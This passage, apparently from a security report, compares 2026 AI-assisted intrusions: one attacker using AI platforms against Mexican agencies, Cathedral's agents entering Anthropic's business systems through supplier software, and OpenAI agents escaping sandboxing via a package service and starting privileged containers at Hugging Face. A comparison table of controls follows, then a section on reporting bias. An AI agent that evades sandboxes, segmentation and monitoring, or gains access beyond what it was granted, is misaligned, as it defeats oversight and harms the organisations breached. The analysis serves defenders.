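*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a page on an AI reference wiki, reports a case from early 2026 in which one person with no known link to a state used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government bodies for about seven weeks. The security company Gambit reconstructed the campaign from materials it recovered from the attacker. If the account is right, one person did work that would previously have taken a team. The wiki is a secondhand source, so this case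 is best read as support for the FortiGate finding about scale.

### Anthropic's own business systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools to the US government and companies, sent its AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. The agents found a way in through other companies' software in less than 12 hours, as *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reports.

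The fullest account of both sides is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news story relaying the *Washington Post*'s reading of Cathedral's draft report. Cathedral said its researchers had gained access to meeting notes, salaries, job offers and staff conversations about advanced models. It described the result as a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in everyday business software had been enough to get into one of the most advanced organisations.

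Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It denied that the researchers had accessed model weights, the code of its AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking programme rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had minimised its access to data.

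By Anthropic's account, Cathedral spent several days attacking the company's own software without success before it turned to the outside tools. The 12 hours may therefore cover only the part of the attack that worked, which makes them look less alarming. The failed attempts also suggest that Anthropic's software was a real obstacle, and that the attackers went around it through suppliers, as OpenAI's agents went around the outbound controls through the package service.

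Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the *Washington Post*. He thought that Cathedral had found a serious problem, that outside applications connected to a company's systems cause problems for everyone, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His opinion, the only outside one in the story, falls between the two companies' positions.

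Detection went better than at OpenAI or Hugging Face, if Anthropic's account is accurate. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut the access the same day, then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed fixes. "Some of the activity" leaves open how much the monitoring missed.

It is unclear whether segmentation kept the researchers away from the model weights. They reached only business systems, which is consistent with good internal boundaries, but Cathedral says it held back on purpose. A criminal would not have held back, so the case can't show where the boundaries would have stopped one.

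### The same controls in three cases

The espionage and Mexican cases contain too little about the victims' controls for a comparison. The other three cases overlap on several.

| Control | OpenAI and Hugging Face | FortiGate campaign | Cathedral at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller attack surface | A shared package service was the way out; public dataset processing was the way in | Open management pages let the attacker in; closed ports stopped some later steps | Outside business software was the way in |
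| Fixing flaws | Held the agents for about two days | Stopped known exploits | Own software withstood several days of attempts |
| Sandboxing | Failed at OpenAI; Modal says its isolation held | Not reported | Not reported |
| Limited accounts | A narrow login held; an over-broad one opened several clusters | Reused passwords helped the attacker | Not reported |
| Segmentation | A VPN key got around it | Firewall files gave away VPN logins | Possibly held, but Cathedral says it held back |
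| Detection | Alarms, but slow or mistaken responses | Found through the attacker's open server | Some activity flagged; access cut the same day |

In all three cases, the attacker got in through something the defender had deliberately connected to the outside: a package service, a management page, or a supplier's tool. An organisation can usually switch off the management page, but it needs the other two, so the realistic aim is to limit what an intruder gains by taking them over. OpenAI's package service held administrator keys, FortiGate's files held VPN passwords, and Hugging Face's dataset programs could read secrets that opened other systems.

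Patching helped most against the weakest attacker. It completely blocked the FortiGate campaign's old exploits but did little against agents that could find a new flaw. Limits on accounts worked more consistently across attackers, although the refusal that stopped a GPT-5.6 agent at Hugging Face is a single observation.

Application allowlisting barely appears in these cases. Hugging Face responded with stricter admission controls, which are similar to an allowlist because they set rules for what may start on a cluster. The agents had started their own containers with full access to the underlying machine. A rule against such containers would have blocked that step, but the agents would still have had the stolen credentials.

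### Which intrusions become reports

When a control stops an attack at the first step, there is usually nothing to report. Suppose AI attackers try 1,000 organisations, 900 of which have strong segmentation, and break into 2% of those 900 and 18% of the other 100. Each group then has 18 victims. Segmentation cut the risk to a ninth, but anyone who read only the reports would conclude that it made no difference, because half of the reported victims had it.

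The table has the same problem. Modal's isolation and Anthropic's own software appear in it only because the attackers got in elsewhere and someone then wrote about the whole episode. If Cathedral had found nothing after days of failed attempts, it would have had little reason to publish.

Case reports also cover only the attackers who were detected. The OpenAI agents took thousands of actions a day without trying to be quiet, and the FortiGate attacker left victims' data on an open server. A careful spy using the same models may have been inside other networks throughout 2026 without anyone reporting it. The known cases therefore probably overstate how noisy AI attackers are and how well alarms work against them.

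The organizations that publish these reports also choose which facts to include. An AI company can describe an attack to show off its monitoring, a start-up can time a disclosure to attract customers, and a victim can limit its statement to what it must admit. The Hugging Face case is the most reliable of the five, mainly because two companies with different interests published overlapping accounts that readers can compare.

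The FortiGate report usefully includes failures, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. The 600 management pages the attacker got into could be one in ten of those tried or one in a thousand, so the report doesn't show how common weak protection was. The files Amazon recovered may include the attacker's scanning results. A count of the devices that refused every password, split by whether they required multi-factor authentication, would be better evidence on that control than another account of a successful break-in.
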